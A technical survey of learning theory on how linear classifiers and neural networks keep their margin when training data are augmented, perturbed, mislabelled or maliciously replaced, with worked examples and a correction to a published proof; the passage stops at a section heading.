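# Training on partly perturbed or corrupted data: when a classifier keeps its margin on clean data, and the proven limits

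## Margins, losses and the four ways a training set can be altered

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to a class, such as labeling an email "spam" or "not spam". A training algorithm fits this rule to a training set, a list of labeled inputs. The classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where it switches from one class to the other, and its margin is the smallest distance from the data to that boundary. A classifier with a wide margin gives the same answers when its inputs shift a little, and learning theory links wide margins to low error on new data.

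Engineers add distorted copies of images to training sets on purpose, annotators make mistakes, and attackers plant bad examples. An attacker may need very little money. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites a demonstration that a buyer of expired web domains could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images. For several kinds of alteration, researchers have proved how much of a training set can be changed before the classifier loses its margin on the clean data. Most of the terms in those proofs appear in the simplest case, a straight line between two groups of points.

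### Linear classifiers and their margins

Each input is a vector x with a label y, either +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of ⟨w,x⟩, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Its boundary is the line through the origin perpendicular to w (a hyperplane in higher dimensions). The product y⟨w,x⟩, here called the point's score, is positive exactly when the prediction is right. A dataset is linearly separable if some w gives every point a positive score.

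Take four points in the plane: (2, 1) and (4, 3) with label +1, and (−2, 2) and (−5, −1) with label −1. The vector w = (4, 3) gives them scores of 11, 25, 2 and 23, so it separates them. The scores are not yet distances, since doubling w doubles them all and leaves the boundary where it was. Dividing by the length of w, which is 5, turns them into distances of 2.2, 5, 0.4 and 4.6. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that this division gives the true distance from a point to the boundary. The margin of w is the smallest of these numbers:

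margin(w) = min y⟨w,x⟩ / ‖w‖, with the minimum over all points of the dataset.

The margin here is 0.4. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019) interpret the margin as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes w misclassify some point.

A better choice is w = (1, 0), whose boundary is the vertical axis. The distances become 2, 4, 2 and 5, and the margin is 2. No other line through the origin beats it. For any w = (a, b) of length 1, the points (2, 1) and (−2, 2) have scores 2a + b and 2a − 2b. Counting the first score twice, the average of the three is 2a, which cannot exceed 2, so the smaller score cannot exceed 2 either. The maximum margin of this dataset is therefore γ = 2. (Some authors let the boundary miss the origin by adding an offset to ⟨w,x⟩; that would raise γ here to about 2.06.)

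A margin means nothing without a scale. Multiply every input by ten and the margin grows tenfold, though the problem has not become any easier. Theorems therefore also fix a bound R on the length of the inputs, and what counts is the ratio R/γ. The textbook's guarantee for the maximum-margin classifier shows how. If it learns from m points, all from a source that some classifier separates with margin γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new data is at most

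2(R/γ)/√m + √(2 ln(2/δ)/m).

For 10,000 training points and the four-point example's ratio of about 2.55, the bound is 8.4% at 99% confidence. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, which is why margins interest people who work with very long input vectors.

### Losses, gradient descent and the weight of a point

To find w, a training algorithm minimises a loss, a penalty that falls as the score s of a point rises. Two losses carry nearly all the theory. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), and it vanishes once the score reaches 1. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which keeps shrinking and never reaches zero. Gradient descent lowers the total loss by repeated small steps in the direction of steepest decrease. For both losses a step has the same form:

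new w = w + η · (sum over all points of g(s) · y x).

Here η is the step size. Each point pulls w towards its own vector y x with strength g(s), the point's gradient weight. For the hinge loss, this weight is 1 when s is below 1 and 0 otherwise. For the logistic loss, it is 1/(1 + e^s), as Cesa-Bianchi (2026) derives in the lecture notes *Logistic regression and surrogate loss functions*. The logistic weight is close to 1 for a badly misclassified point, one half on the boundary, and close to 0 for a point that w already fits well.

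In the example, every score is above 1 at w = (4, 3), so the hinge loss gives all four points zero weight and training stops with a margin of 0.4, unless the algorithm also penalises the length of w. Under the logistic loss, the point nearest the boundary, (−2, 2), has weight 0.119, while (2, 1) has weight 0.00002 and the other two have far less. One step with η = 1 therefore depends almost entirely on (−2, 2). It moves w to about (4.24, 2.76) and raises the margin from 0.4 to 0.58.

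The same thing happens on any linearly separable dataset. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns w towards the maximum-margin direction, provided the steps are small enough. The loss doesn't include the margin, but as w grows longer, the gradient weight of a fitted point behaves like e^(−s), so the points with the lowest scores supply almost the whole gradient. This tendency to pick one particular solution among the many that fit the data is called implicit bias. The margin converges slowly. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, while the gap between the current margin and γ is of order 1/log t, so halving that gap requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

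If (4, 3) is given the wrong label, its score at w = (4, 3) is −25 and its gradient weight is 1 to ten decimal places, more than eight times the weights of the other three points combined. A mislabelled point keeps its influence for as long as the classifier contradicts its label, while well-fitted points lose theirs. Part of what stops a few bad points from dominating the gradient once the many good ones have been fitted is that clean points regain weight as soon as the bad ones pull w away from them. A large clean group that pulls in one direction can then outweigh the bad ones.

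### The normalised margin of a network

The distance from a point to a neural network's decision boundary is hard to compute, so theorists usually work with a substitute. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) consider networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when all their weights are multiplied by a positive number c. Fully connected networks with ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero) have this property if they lack bias terms, and L is then the number of layers. To define the normalised margin, Lyu and Li multiply the output at each training point by the correct label, take the smallest result, and divide it by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights.

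With one layer, the normalised margin is the distance from the point to the boundary. With more layers, it is not a distance in input space, because it depends on how the network spreads a function over its weights. For example, a toy network with one input and two weights computes θ₁θ₂x, so L = 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give the function x, with the boundary at 0. The point x = 1 with label +1 is at distance 1 from the boundary in both cases, but its normalised margin is 0.5 with the first weights and about 0.24 with the second.

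However, Lyu and Li note that dividing the normalised margin by a bound on how fast the output can change as the input moves gives a lower bound on the distance. A guarantee on the normalised margin therefore gives a guarantee on the distance, though possibly a weak one.

### Four alterations that share a vocabulary

Words like "noisy", "corrupted" and "poisoned" cover alterations with little in common mathematically. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attackers by whether they can insert or modify training samples, and by whether they also control the labels. The theorems depend on both distinctions, which also apply to well-meant alterations.

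The mildest alteration is data augmentation, which leaves the dataset intact and adds perturbed copies with correct labels. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, analyse it for an original set S and an artificial set S′. They make no assumption about which separator the training algorithm returns, so they study the smallest margin on S alone among all linear separators of S and S′ together. Without any copies this margin is zero, because they count a point on the boundary as separated. In the four-point example, w = (1, 1) puts the boundary exactly through (−2, 2). The copies are added to exclude separators with little or no margin on S.

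A training set can also be altered by moving a fraction ρ of its points by at most r each. Their labels stay correct, and the learner never sees their original positions. In *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) do this to image datasets by splitting the training images into parts A and B and perturbing only A. They use adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step to raise the current model's loss as far as possible. They then measure the share of held-out images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may move each one by up to a fixed distance. This also measures margin, since it counts the new images for which the attack finds no boundary within that distance.

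Charles and colleagues, who study adversarial training of linear classifiers, instead measure the margin on the unperturbed training points. Either measure makes sense here, because moving a point by a distance r changes its distance to a linear boundary by at most r. A classifier with margin m on the perturbed points therefore has a margin of at least m − r on the originals. An attacker can also make alterations of this kind, which NIST calls clean-label poisoning. NIST gives the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another outside process supplies the label.

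Flipped labels break that link with the original points. The input is unchanged, but its label is wrong, through chance or malice. Suppose again that (4, 3) has the label −1. The vector w = (2, −3) then fits all four labels as given, so it misclassifies (4, 3) by its true label. Any classifier that fits every label in such a training set must get every flipped point wrong, so it cannot have a positive margin on the correctly labelled originals. The margin therefore has to be measured on new data. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, use the expected normalised margin of a two-layer network on new points with correct labels. This is an average, whereas Lyu and Li take the minimum over the training set, so it can be positive even if a few new points are misclassified. Benign overfitting means fitting all the training labels, including the wrong ones,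 while still classifying new clean data almost optimally.

The harshest setting is malicious noise, which dates to work by Leslie Valiant in 1985. In the version in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024), the learner requests training points one at a time. With probability 1 − ρ it receives a clean point, and otherwise an adversary may supply any input with any label. The adversary knows the algorithm and its entire history and has unlimited computing power. Its choice of input matters as much as its choice of label, because a point's pull on w is its gradient weight times the length of x, and only the weight is capped at 1.

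Shen assumes that the clean points have a margin of at least γ and proves that the learned classifier has a low error rate on new clean data. The theorem does not guarantee a margin for the classifier itself.

The fraction of altered points in one setting therefore means little in another. Perturbed copies can outnumber the originals many times over and still all be correctly labeled, but no algorithm can cope with an adversary who replaces half of the points.

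| Alteration | Labels | Where researchers look for a good margin | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add perturbed copies, keep the originals | Correct | Original training points | How many copies, and of what size, rule out every separator with a small margin? |
| Perturb a fraction in place | Correct | Unperturbed training points in the linear theorems; held-out data under attack in experiments | Does training on some perturbed points also protect the others? |
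| Flip a fraction of the labels | Wrong on that fraction | New clean data, through the expected normalised margin | Can a network fit the wrong labels and keep its margin elsewhere? |
| Let an adversary replace a fraction | Whatever the adversary likes | New clean data, through the error rate; the margin is an assumption about the clean points | How large a fraction can an efficient algorithm tolerate? |

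## Why a clean majority steers the gradient, and when it stops doing so

Suppose gradient descent starts at w = 0. Every score is then zero, so under the logistic loss every point has the same gradient weight, one half, whether it is clean or corrupted. The direction of the first step therefore depends only on the sum of the vectors y x, and it is easy to calculate how many corrupted points would make that sum point in the wrong direction.

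### The first step

Let u be the unit vector that attains the maximum margin γ on the clean data, and suppose that no input is longer than R. Each clean point contributes at least γ to the sum along u. An adversary who chooses a fraction ρ of the n points can make each of them contribute as little as −R. The component of the sum along u is therefore at least

n · [(1 − ρ)γ − ρR],

which is positive if ρ < γ/(γ + R). For γ = 0.1 and R = 1, the critical fraction is about 9%. No larger fraction is safe for every dataset. If all the clean points lie exactly γ from the boundary and the adversary chooses y x = −Ru for every bad point, the component equals the expression above.

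Milder alterations can affect a much larger fraction of the points before the gradient stops pointing along u. If label flips are random and independent of the inputs, each flipped point cancels one clean point on average, so the sum still tends to point along u for any ρ below one half. A perturbed point with a correct label does even less harm. Moving it by r lowers its contribution by at most r, so the average contribution over all points is at least γ − ρr, which is positive whenever γ > ρr. At this stage, the fraction of perturbed points trades off against the size of the perturbations. An adversary could move 10% of the points by nine times the margin, or 90% of them by 1.1 times the margin, and the first step would still have a positive component along u.

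A positive component only guarantees that the step makes an angle of less than 90° with the best separator, but the step often does better. In the previous section's dataset, (2, 1) and (4, 3) have label +1, and (−2, 2) and (−5, −1) have label −1. Flipping the label of (4, 3) corrupts 25% of the data, just under this dataset's critical fraction of 28%. The sum of the vectors y x is then (5, −3). Used as a weight vector, this sum classifies all four points by their true labels, including the mislabelled one, with a margin of 1.2 (the maximum is 2).

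### How bad points gain weight

Training starts well but soon begins to fit the false label. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives w = (0.25, −0.15). The three clean points now have positive scores, and their gradient weights have fallen to between 0.25 and 0.41. The weight of (4, 3) has risen to 0.63, because w classifies it against its false label, and its share of the total weight has grown from 25% to 39%. The second step is almost perpendicular to u, and after the third step w classifies (4, 3) by its false label. From then on, the direction of w approaches (2, −3), the maximum-margin separator for the four points with their given labels.

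So after the first step, the bad points' influence depends on their share of the total gradient weight, here called q, rather than their share of the dataset, ρ. An inequality that Bao (2026) uses in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* makes this precise. On clean data, any weighted average of the vectors y x has a component of at least γ along u, because each vector does. With bad points present, that component is at least (1 − q)γ − qR. This is the first-step formula with q in place of ρ, and q equals ρ only at the start.

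The share q can become very large. A clean point with score s has a gradient weight below e^(−s), while a misclassified bad point has a weight of at least one half. Once the clean scores exceed 14.5, a million clean points together have less weight than one misclassified bad point. If w starts to misclassify clean points, those points regain their weight, as the previous section explained. But if some value of w fits both the clean and the bad points, nothing prevents the bad points from moving w toward that value.

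For perturbed points with correct labels, the corresponding bound is γ − qr. Since q is at most 1, the bound stays positive throughout training if r < γ. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved a bound of this kind for training that perturbs every point at every step.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that a linear classifier trained on randomly corrupted labels first learns to predict the true labels and later memorizes the wrong ones. Their data form two Gaussian clouds around opposite centres, and each label has a fixed probability of being replaced by the result of a coin toss. For on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the gradient stays well correlated with the line between the centres, and the classifier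 gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled points. Meanwhile, the clean points' weights in the gradient shrink and the mislabelled points' weights grow. In the end the classifier fits every wrong label. The theorem requires tight clouds and enough dimensions for a linear classifier to fit the noise.

Neural networks behave similarly. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell handwritten sevens from nines after flipping 40% of the labels. At first, the summed gradient of the clean images was about 1.5 times as long as that of the mislabelled images, which matches the 60/40 split between them. This ratio fell to about 1 by the time the test error reached its minimum. Until then, the network's error on the mislabelled images, measured against their false labels, rose from 50%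 towards 100%, and it began to fit those labels only afterwards.

The explanation for the early phase assumes that, within each true class, the mislabelled images' gradient points exactly opposite to the clean images' gradient. A step on the noisy data is then the same as a shorter step on correctly labelled data. At 40% noise, the first step is one fifth of the full length. With ten classes, the clean images start with a bigger advantage because random errors are spread over nine wrong classes. At 40% noise, the initial ratio is about 13.5 for each output of the network. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) found the same early phase in the network's predictions, with confidence usually rising fastest for the true class, even on mislabelled examples.

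### Training to the limit

When the perturbations are small, training on the altered data leads to the maximum-margin separator of the altered set, because the limit that Soudry and colleagues identified depends only on the data the algorithm sees. Call this separator's unit vector v. Suppose that the alteration moved some points by at most r < γ and left their labels correct. We can then bound the margin of v on the clean data in three steps.

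1. The old separator u still has a distance of at least γ from the points left intact and at least γ − r from the moved ones. The altered set is therefore linearly separable, and its maximum margin is at least γ − r.
2. Since v attains that maximum, every point in the altered set lies at least γ − r from the boundary of v. This includes all the intact points.
3. The original of a moved point lies within r of its new position, so its distance from the boundary is at least γ − 2r.

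The fraction ρ does not appear in the argument, so the result holds even if every point has moved. The guaranteed margin is positive on intact points for all r < γ, but on the original positions of moved points it is positive only for r < γ/2. Without a limit on ρ, the condition r < γ cannot be relaxed much. Li, Fang and colleagues note that for any r above γ, the dataset can be made inseparable by moving points by at most r.

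With larger perturbations, a single point can remove almost the whole margin. Suppose all the positive points are at +1 on a line and all the negative points are at −1. The best threshold is 0, and its margin is 1. If one positive point moves to −0.8, only thresholds between −1 and −0.8 separate the classes, and the one with the widest margin is −0.9. It still classifies all the original points correctly, but the margin of the negatives has fallen from 1 to 0.1. Adding a million more positives at +1 would not move this threshold, because they are far from it.

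A threshold other than zero requires an offset, which a linear classifier can learn if each input has an extra coordinate equal to 1. Soudry and colleagues warn that gradient descent then treats the offset as one more weight and generally doesn't reach the usual maximum-margin classifier. In this example, the usual maximum-margin classifier and the one gradient descent approaches both have their threshold at −0.9. If the two classes are equally large, the first step puts the threshold at 0, so the margin is 1 after one step but 0.1 in the limit.

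The damage grows gradually with the size of the perturbation. If the positive point moves left by r, the threshold moves to −r/2 and the margin of the negatives shrinks to 1 − r/2. This holds until r = 2, when the moved point reaches the negatives. The margin here is larger than the general guarantee of γ − r for intact points.

Training may also end long before the limit matters, since the margin converges so slowly. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The training error was zero after 2,000 epochs, and the next 2,000 lowered the validation error only from 8.92% to 8.9%. In Bao's simulations of linear classifiers, most of the turn towards the maximum-margin direction happens early, but Bao's proven guarantee for this phase is weaker. If all inputs have length at most 1 and γ = 0.1, the guaranteed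 cosine of the angle between w and the best separator is about 0.1, or at best about 0.3 for favourable datasets. Slow convergence therefore delays both the harm from a badly placed point and the full margin on clean data.

The limit also depends on the algorithm. Adam is a widely used variant of gradient descent that rescales each coordinate of the gradient. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) gives conditions under which Adam first comes close to maximising a different margin, which divides the score by the largest coordinate of w instead of its length, and reaches a good ordinary margin only much later. The delay depends on a small constant ε in the algorithm, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. The number of steps is exponential in a power of 1/ε if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and polynomial if it shrinks more slowly.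 The three-step argument still works for a classifier that maximises this other margin, but r and γ must then measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates.

### Keeping the bad points' share small

Corrupted points need a different argument because bounding r does not protect the clean points from a false label. A proof has to keep q small another way, most simply by stopping training early.

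A general estimate shows why this helps. For a convex loss such as the logistic loss, taking a gradient step with a small enough η from each of two weight vectors never moves them further apart. If gradient descent is run once on the clean data and once on the corrupted data, with the loss averaged over the points, replacing a fraction ρ of the points changes each step by at most 2ηρR. After t steps, the two weight vectors therefore differ by at most 2ηρRt. This bound is useful only early in training, because it grows in proportion to t while the weights of the clean run eventually grow only like log t.

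Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer and a squared loss. The inputs form tight clusters, each with a single true label, and an adversary may change some of the labels in every cluster, up to one quarter when there are two classes labelled +1 and −1. Inputs in the same cluster affect the weights in nearly the same way, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones at first. To fit the wrong labels, the network would have to distinguish almost identical inputs, which requires weights far from their starting values.

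If training of a wide enough network stops after a specified number of steps, the network correctly classifies every input within a distance ε₀ of a cluster centre, so the centres have an input margin of at least ε₀. The guaranteed margin may be small, because the largest ε₀ the theorem allows shrinks like 1/K² even if the centres are well spread out.

Early stopping can also greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study Gaussian inputs with noisy labels and at least as many dimensions as training points. For a broad class of such problems, gradient descent with early stopping comes close to the lowest possible error rate with polynomially many samples. Any classifier that fits all the training labels, including the one that gradient descent approaches in the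 limit, needs at least exponentially many to do as well. The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists, but that time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so an engineer would have to find it another way, for example with clean validation data.

Another remedy is to change the gradient weights. The logistic loss already caps them at 1, but this doesn't help when the weights of the clean points are close to zero. Some losses also reduce the weight of badly misclassified points. One example is the loss 1 − p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the given label at score s. Its gradient weight is p(1 − p), which is about 10⁻¹¹ at a score of −25, where the logistic weight is almost 1. However, a clean point also loses its influence if the classifier starts out badly wrong about it.

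Liu, Razavian and colleagues keep the usual loss and add a term that draws the network towards its earlier predictions. This term counteracts the influence of false labels and maintains that of clean examples. In their experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, it prevented the network from memorising the false labels. Some algorithms for malicious noise go further and reweight the training points.

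The last option is to assume data on which the gradient weights stay balanced without any intervention. If no point ever has more than C times the weight of another, then q/(1 − q) is at most Cρ/(1 − ρ). Every step then has a positive component along u if ρ/(1 − ρ) < γ/(CR), which is the first-step condition, stricter by a factor of C. Frei and colleagues prove such a bound for two-layer networks when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training points. Such inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the network can fit a mislabelled point about as fast as a clean one, with little effect on the other points.

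## Randomly perturbed copies: how many are needed and how large they must be

Perturbed copies carry correct labels, so they add no gradient toward a false label. They are added to rule out classifiers that fit the original points with little or no margin, and Rajput and colleagues ask how many copies that takes. Their guarantees concern the worst-case margin, which is the smallest margin on the originals that any linear separator of the originals and copies together can have. The boundary need not pass through the origin, so a separator has an offset as well as a weight vector w.

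The worst-case margin cannot exceed γ, because every separator of the enlarged set also separates the originals. If the copies make the set inseparable, the guarantee applies to no classifier.

### Why every point may need its own copies

In d dimensions, adding d or fewer points never guarantees a positive margin, no matter where they are placed. A separator has d + 1 adjustable numbers, so with at most d added points, one can always move some separator until it touches an original point without crossing an added one.

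Adding d + 1 well-placed points can raise the guaranteed margin to γ. In the plane, suppose two added points labeled +1 lie on the maximum-margin line, with one labeled −1 between them. Even if points are allowed to lie on the separating line, a line can separate the two labels only by passing through all three points, so only the maximum-margin line remains. The same construction works in any dimension, but using it requires already knowing the best classifier. The added points also don't resemble real data, since they lie on the boundary, where neither label is right.

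In practice, augmentation keeps each copy within some distance r of its original. Some datasets then need at least as many copies as points to guarantee a positive margin. Rajput and colleagues build one by placing the positive points on the parabola x₂ = x₁², at x₁ = 3, 10, 24 and so on, where each value is twice the previous one plus 4. Suppose the dataset has the first three of these points, (3, 9), (10, 100) and (24, 576), and one negative point at (0, −1000), with r = 1. The tangent to the parabola at (10, 100) is the line x₂ = 20x₁ − 100. The other two positive points lie above it, at distances of 2.4 and 9.8, and the negative point lies 45 below it, so no copy within distance 1 of those three points can cross the line. If (10, 100) has no copies, the tangent separates the whole enlarged set. But it passes through (10, 100), so its margin is zero, while the maximum margin of this dataset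 is about 504.

The other tangents work in the same way, so if any one of the positive points has no copy, the margin can be zero. The same construction works for larger r with wider spacing. Gradient descent on the logistic loss would eventually find a wide-margin separator here even without copies, but a training run that stops once it has classified every point correctly might not.

One copy per point is rarely enough to guarantee a positive margin. A linear boundary that keeps all of a point's copies on one side also keeps their convex hull there. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains the copies (in the plane, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them). If the point lies strictly inside the hull, the boundary cannot touch it. Enclosing a point takes three copies in the plane and d + 1 in d dimensions. If d + 1 copies are placed to enclose every point and the enlarged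 set stays separable, the margin is positive, though it may be tiny.

### Noise as long as the margin

Suppose each copy is x + z, where z has length r and a uniformly random direction. When the dimension d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the component of z towards a given boundary is typically about r/√d. The probability that this component exceeds a is at most e^(−da²/(2r²)). In 1,000 dimensions, noise of length γ usually moves a copy only about γ/32 towards or away from the boundary.

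Such copies barely constrain the classifier. Take the maximum-margin boundary and slide it towards the positive points until it is only a distance a from the nearest one. It still separates the enlarged set unless some copy has moved more than a towards the boundary. With M copies in total, Rajput and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-case margin ≤ r · √(2 ln(M/δ)/d).

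For 100 points in 1,000 dimensions with 10,000 copies each (a million in total), r = γ and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.19γ. Raising it to 0.5γ would take about e^120 copies, or roughly 10^52. A limit formula for random points on a sphere, given in *Facets of spherical random polytopes* (2019), leads to a similar number. By that formula, a single point needs about e^144 copies before their convex hull contains a ball with a radius of half the noise length.

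These numbers are for the worst separator, and gradient descent does much better in the limit. With 99% probability, none of the million copies moves more than 0.19γ towards the originals' maximum-margin boundary, so that boundary stays at least 0.81γ from every original and copy. For boundaries through the origin, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin separator of the enlarged set, whose margin is therefore also at least 0.81γ. Gradient descent on the originals alone would approach a margin of γ, so the copies don't improve the margin if training runs long enough.

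### How long the noise can be

Most of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, so it can be much longer than γ without moving copies across it, but there is a limit. Rajput and colleagues consider two points with opposite labels at a distance of 2γ. If the positive point has at least 16d copies and r is at least about 15√d·γ, the enlarged set is inseparable with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−d/6). In that case, many copies of the positive point land beyond the negative point, on all sides of the line through the two originals, so the convex hull of these copies and the positive point contains the negative point.

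When data are no longer separable, one can still look for a classifier with a slightly negative margin, which allows points to lie a short distance on the wrong side of its boundary. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021) study this problem in *Tractability from overparametrization*. They note that it would arise if separable data were observed only after each point had moved a distance r greater than the margin γ. The original separator then misclassifies some points, but none lies further than r − γ on the wrong side.

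Between noise that is too short to constrain the classifier and noise that destroys separability, Rajput and colleagues find a useful range. Let every point have N copies, with N at least a constant C times d, and let

r = √(d/(β ln N)) · γ

for a constant β, which trades the length of the noise against the risk of losing separability. With high probability, the enlarged set is separable and every separator has a margin on the originals of at least

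h = r · √(ln(N/d)/(8d)).

Substituting r into h cancels the dimension except inside the logarithms, and leaves γ · √(ln(N/d)/(8β ln N)). With N = 10d, this fraction of γ shrinks as d grows, but only like 1/√(ln d). With N = d², it is γ/(4√β) in every dimension. Rajput and colleagues therefore say that keeping a constant fraction of γ takes order nd² copies for n points, and leave open whether fewer would be enough. But their formula gives a constant fraction for any fixed power of d above the first, such as N = d^1.1, although the fraction is then smaller than with d². It remains open whether order d copies per point would be enough.

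### The ball around each point

The proof shows that the convex hull of a point's random copies contains the whole ball of radius h around the point, which is stronger than containing the point alone. A boundary that keeps all the copies on one side is therefore at least h away from the point.

Suppose that the hull does not contain this ball. Some flat face of the hull then passes within h of the point, with d copies at its corners and the other N − d copies all on the near side of the plane through it. For any one choice of d corners, this is very unlikely. A random copy lands beyond a plane at distance h with probability at least c·e^(−4h²d/r²), where c is a constant, and for the chosen h this equals c/√(N/d). The probability that all the other copies miss that region is roughly e^(−c√(Nd)). There are at most (eN/d)^d choices of corners, so with t = N/d the probability that any such face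 exists is at most about

exp( d · (1 + ln t − c√t) ).

The square root grows faster than the logarithm, so once t exceeds some constant C, the expression falls below e^(−d), which gives the condition N ≥ Cd. Rajput and colleagues adapted the estimate from a pure geometry paper, *About the isotropy constant of random convex sets* (Alonso-Gutiérrez, 2007). Over n points, the probability that any ball is missing is at most n·e^(−d), which is negligible in high dimensions.

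It remains to show that a separator exists. The maximum-margin boundary still separates the enlarged set if no copy moves more than γ towards it. By the bound on a random component, one copy crosses the boundary with probability at most e^(−dγ²/(2r²)) = N^(−β/2). The published proof omits the factor of 1/2 in the exponent and has N^(−β) instead. With the correct exponent, the probability that any of the nN copies crosses is at most n·N^(1−β/2), so β must exceed 2 rather than 1. This correction changes the constants but not how the result depends on d and N.

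Assuming N ≥ Cd, the published condition with β = 2 allows noise of length 7.4γ for 100 points in 1,000 dimensions with 10,000 copies each. It guarantees a margin of about γ/8 with a stated probability of 99%. But if every original lies exactly γ from the maximum-margin boundary, about eight of the million copies cross it at this noise length. Another separator may exist, and its margin would still be at least γ/8, but the proof does not provide one. With β = 4, the corrected bound does give a probability of 99%, for noise of length 5.2γ and a guaranteed margin of about γ/11.

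The theorem gives no value for C, so it may not apply to only ten copies per dimension. In *Negative spherical perceptron*, Stojnic (2013) proved an explicit formula that avoids this constant when the dimension is large. It implies that the hull of 10d random copies contains a ball of radius at least 0.87r/√d. This raises the guarantee from γ/11 to about γ/7 for the shorter noise, and from γ/8 to about γ/5 for the longer. For large N/d, the results of Montanari and colleagues imply a ball four times as wide as the theorem's.

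These balls also lower the upper limit on the noise. If two points from opposite classes lie 2γ apart and both have balls of radius greater than γ, the balls overlap and no linear separator exists. With ten copies per dimension in 1,000 dimensions, that happens by r = 36γ at the latest. Useful noise lengths therefore span less than one order of magnitude here, and choosing one requires at least a rough idea of γ, which practitioners rarely have. Rajput and colleagues cite an empirical study consistent with this, which found that Gaussian noise made image classifiers robust to adversarial attacks only if its variance was particularly high.

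### Copying only some of the points

Every point on the parabola needed its own copy because the points were so far apart. When points lie close together, one ball can protect several of them. Rajput and colleagues remark that it is enough to copy a chosen subset of the points if every point lies within a distance τ of a chosen point with the same label, and τ is at most h/2. The boundary stays at least h away from each chosen point, so it stays at least h − τ, which is at least h/2, away from any point within τ of a chosen one.

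With noise of 7.4γ in the example, both τ and the guaranteed margin are γ/16. With the safer 5.2γ, both are about γ/23. If the 100 points form ten clusters of radius τ, each with a single label, copying only the point at the centre of each cluster takes 100,000 copies instead of a million. The other ninety points have no copies but still have a guaranteed margin. With more data from the same ten clusters, the fraction of points that needs copying falls towards zero, and the guarantee stays the same because the bounds depend on m, the number of points with copies, instead of n.

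This remark is the part of the paper most relevant to small perturbed fractions. It requires clusters far tighter than the margin. The early-stopping theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak also needed tight clusters, but it relied on a majority of correct labels to protect each cluster, while here the copies of one point protect the rest of its cluster. For points spread out like those on the parabola, the chosen set has to be the whole dataset.

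### Classifiers that are not linear

A sufficiently flexible classifier can fit any finite number of copies and still assign the wrong label to a tiny region right next to an original point. Rajput and colleagues therefore need an assumption that rules out such regions to prove anything about nonlinear classifiers. They call a classifier ε-respectful if, whenever a group of training points with the same label fits into a ball of radius ε, the classifier gives that label to the group's entire convex hull. For ε = 0, this only requires fitting the training points. For infinite ε, it requires giving the whole hull of each class a single label, which every linear separator does. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, is ε-respectful for any ε below half the distance D between the two classes.

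The argument about balls also works here with little change. If r is at most ε, all the copies of a point lie in a ball of radius ε, so a respectful classifier labels their hull correctly. If N ≥ Cd, as before, then with probability at least 1 − n·e^(−d) every respectful separator has a margin of at least h. The data need not be linearly separable. A respectful classifier exists if ε is below D/4, because the nearest-neighbour rule is one.

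The noise must also be much shorter. No classifier can have a margin above D/2, and the two conditions together limit r to D/4. With 10,000 copies per point in 1,000 dimensions, the guaranteed margin is then less than 1% of D/2. This limit does not apply if the data are linearly separable and the classifier is respectful for infinite ε. In that case, the noise can be as long as for linear classifiers, with the same guarantee. Rajput and colleagues note that the limit of D/4 may be too cautious, and they leave open the exact range for finite ε.

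Flexible classifiers also need more copies in the worst case. On some datasets with widely spaced points, every original needs at least d + 1 copies for a positive margin, compared with the single copy that the parabola argument requires for linear classifiers. For random noise, the guarantee h cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. In a dataset with one point per class, a classifier can label the hull of the positive point and its copies +1 and everything else −1. This classifier is respectful, and its boundary is as close to the original positive point as the hull's boundary is.

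Whether trained networks are respectful is an empirical question. Rajput and colleagues point to an earlier finding that image networks often keep the same label along the straight line between two images of one class. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) defines a score for each layer of a network based on this idea. For each pair of points that the network assigns to the same class, the procedure places ten evenly spaced points on the segment between their representations and counts how many the rest of the network assigns to that class. Applied to the inputs, this score would test only part of the condition. A hull that encloses a point in 1,000 dimensions has at least 1,001 corners, and a network could be consistent on every segment between two corners while mislabelling a region inside the hull.

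### Noise as a penalty on slope

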